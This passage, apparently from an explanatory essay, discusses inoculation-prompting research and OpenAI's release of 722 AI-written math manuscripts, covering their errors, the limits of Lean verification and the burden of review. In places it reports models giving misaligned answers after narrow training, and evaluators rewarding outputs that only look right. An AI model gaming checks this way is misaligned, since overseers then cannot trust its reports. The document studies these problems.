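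Researchers have since tried to deal with the triggers or replace the method. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests an extra training stage that teaches the model to reply normally even when the inoculation prompt returns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After later training on risky advice, 21% of the model's answers to similar questions were misaligned, compared with 49% without inoculation. On other questions, the rate was 17%, compared with 41% without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

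### The mathematical manuscripts of October 2026

People who know to look for flattery can recognise it fairly quickly, but finding a mistake in a long proof can take a specialist weeks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on the same construction.

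OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The seventeen affected manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release. This is a minimum, since it counts only the errors found by then. The sign error shows that mistakes in related manuscripts aren't independent, so several papers that support one another may all be wrong.

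About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If the check succeeds, the formal conclusion follows from the formal assumptions and definitions. This guarantee is much stronger than a reader's opinion and doesn't depend on how long or obscure the proof is.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes a definition that counts 1 as prime. A computer could confirm every step of the proof, and the result would still be a different theorem.

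In September, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, as a paper with a formal proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. The formal check therefore gave no assurance that the written argument was correct, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

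Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. Scientific American describes an earlier result from OpenAI's model Astra that was less original than it appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Mathematicians who knew the literature had to work that out.

The size of the release made this kind of review difficult. At two weeks each, one person would need almost 28 years to review all 722 manuscripts carefully. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field and found seven notable and only one formally verified. Another mathematician found even the list of summaries overwhelming. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the company had published only ten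 results in August, all with Lean proofs and with manuscripts that people had helped to prepare.

More than half of the main results in the October release still had no formal proof in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

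Those failures would help show how reliable the model is. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and the published work covers 372, or about 9%. That share isn't a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved others, and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

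Reports disagree about how far outsiders have confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, while International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

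Even if every proof is correct, the release doesn't show that the model performs better than its human labels. That would require comparing the model with its labellers on the same cases, but OpenAI gave it open problems, for which no human verdicts existed. A model can also become good at proofs by training on rewards that a program calculates, so there may be no labeller to outperform.

The manuscripts better illustrate how hard such labels would be to collect. A company training a model on mathematicians' judgements of new proofs would have to wait months for careful judgements. If it accepted quick ones, it would risk rewarding proofs that only look right, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved faulty programs after running a few simple tests.
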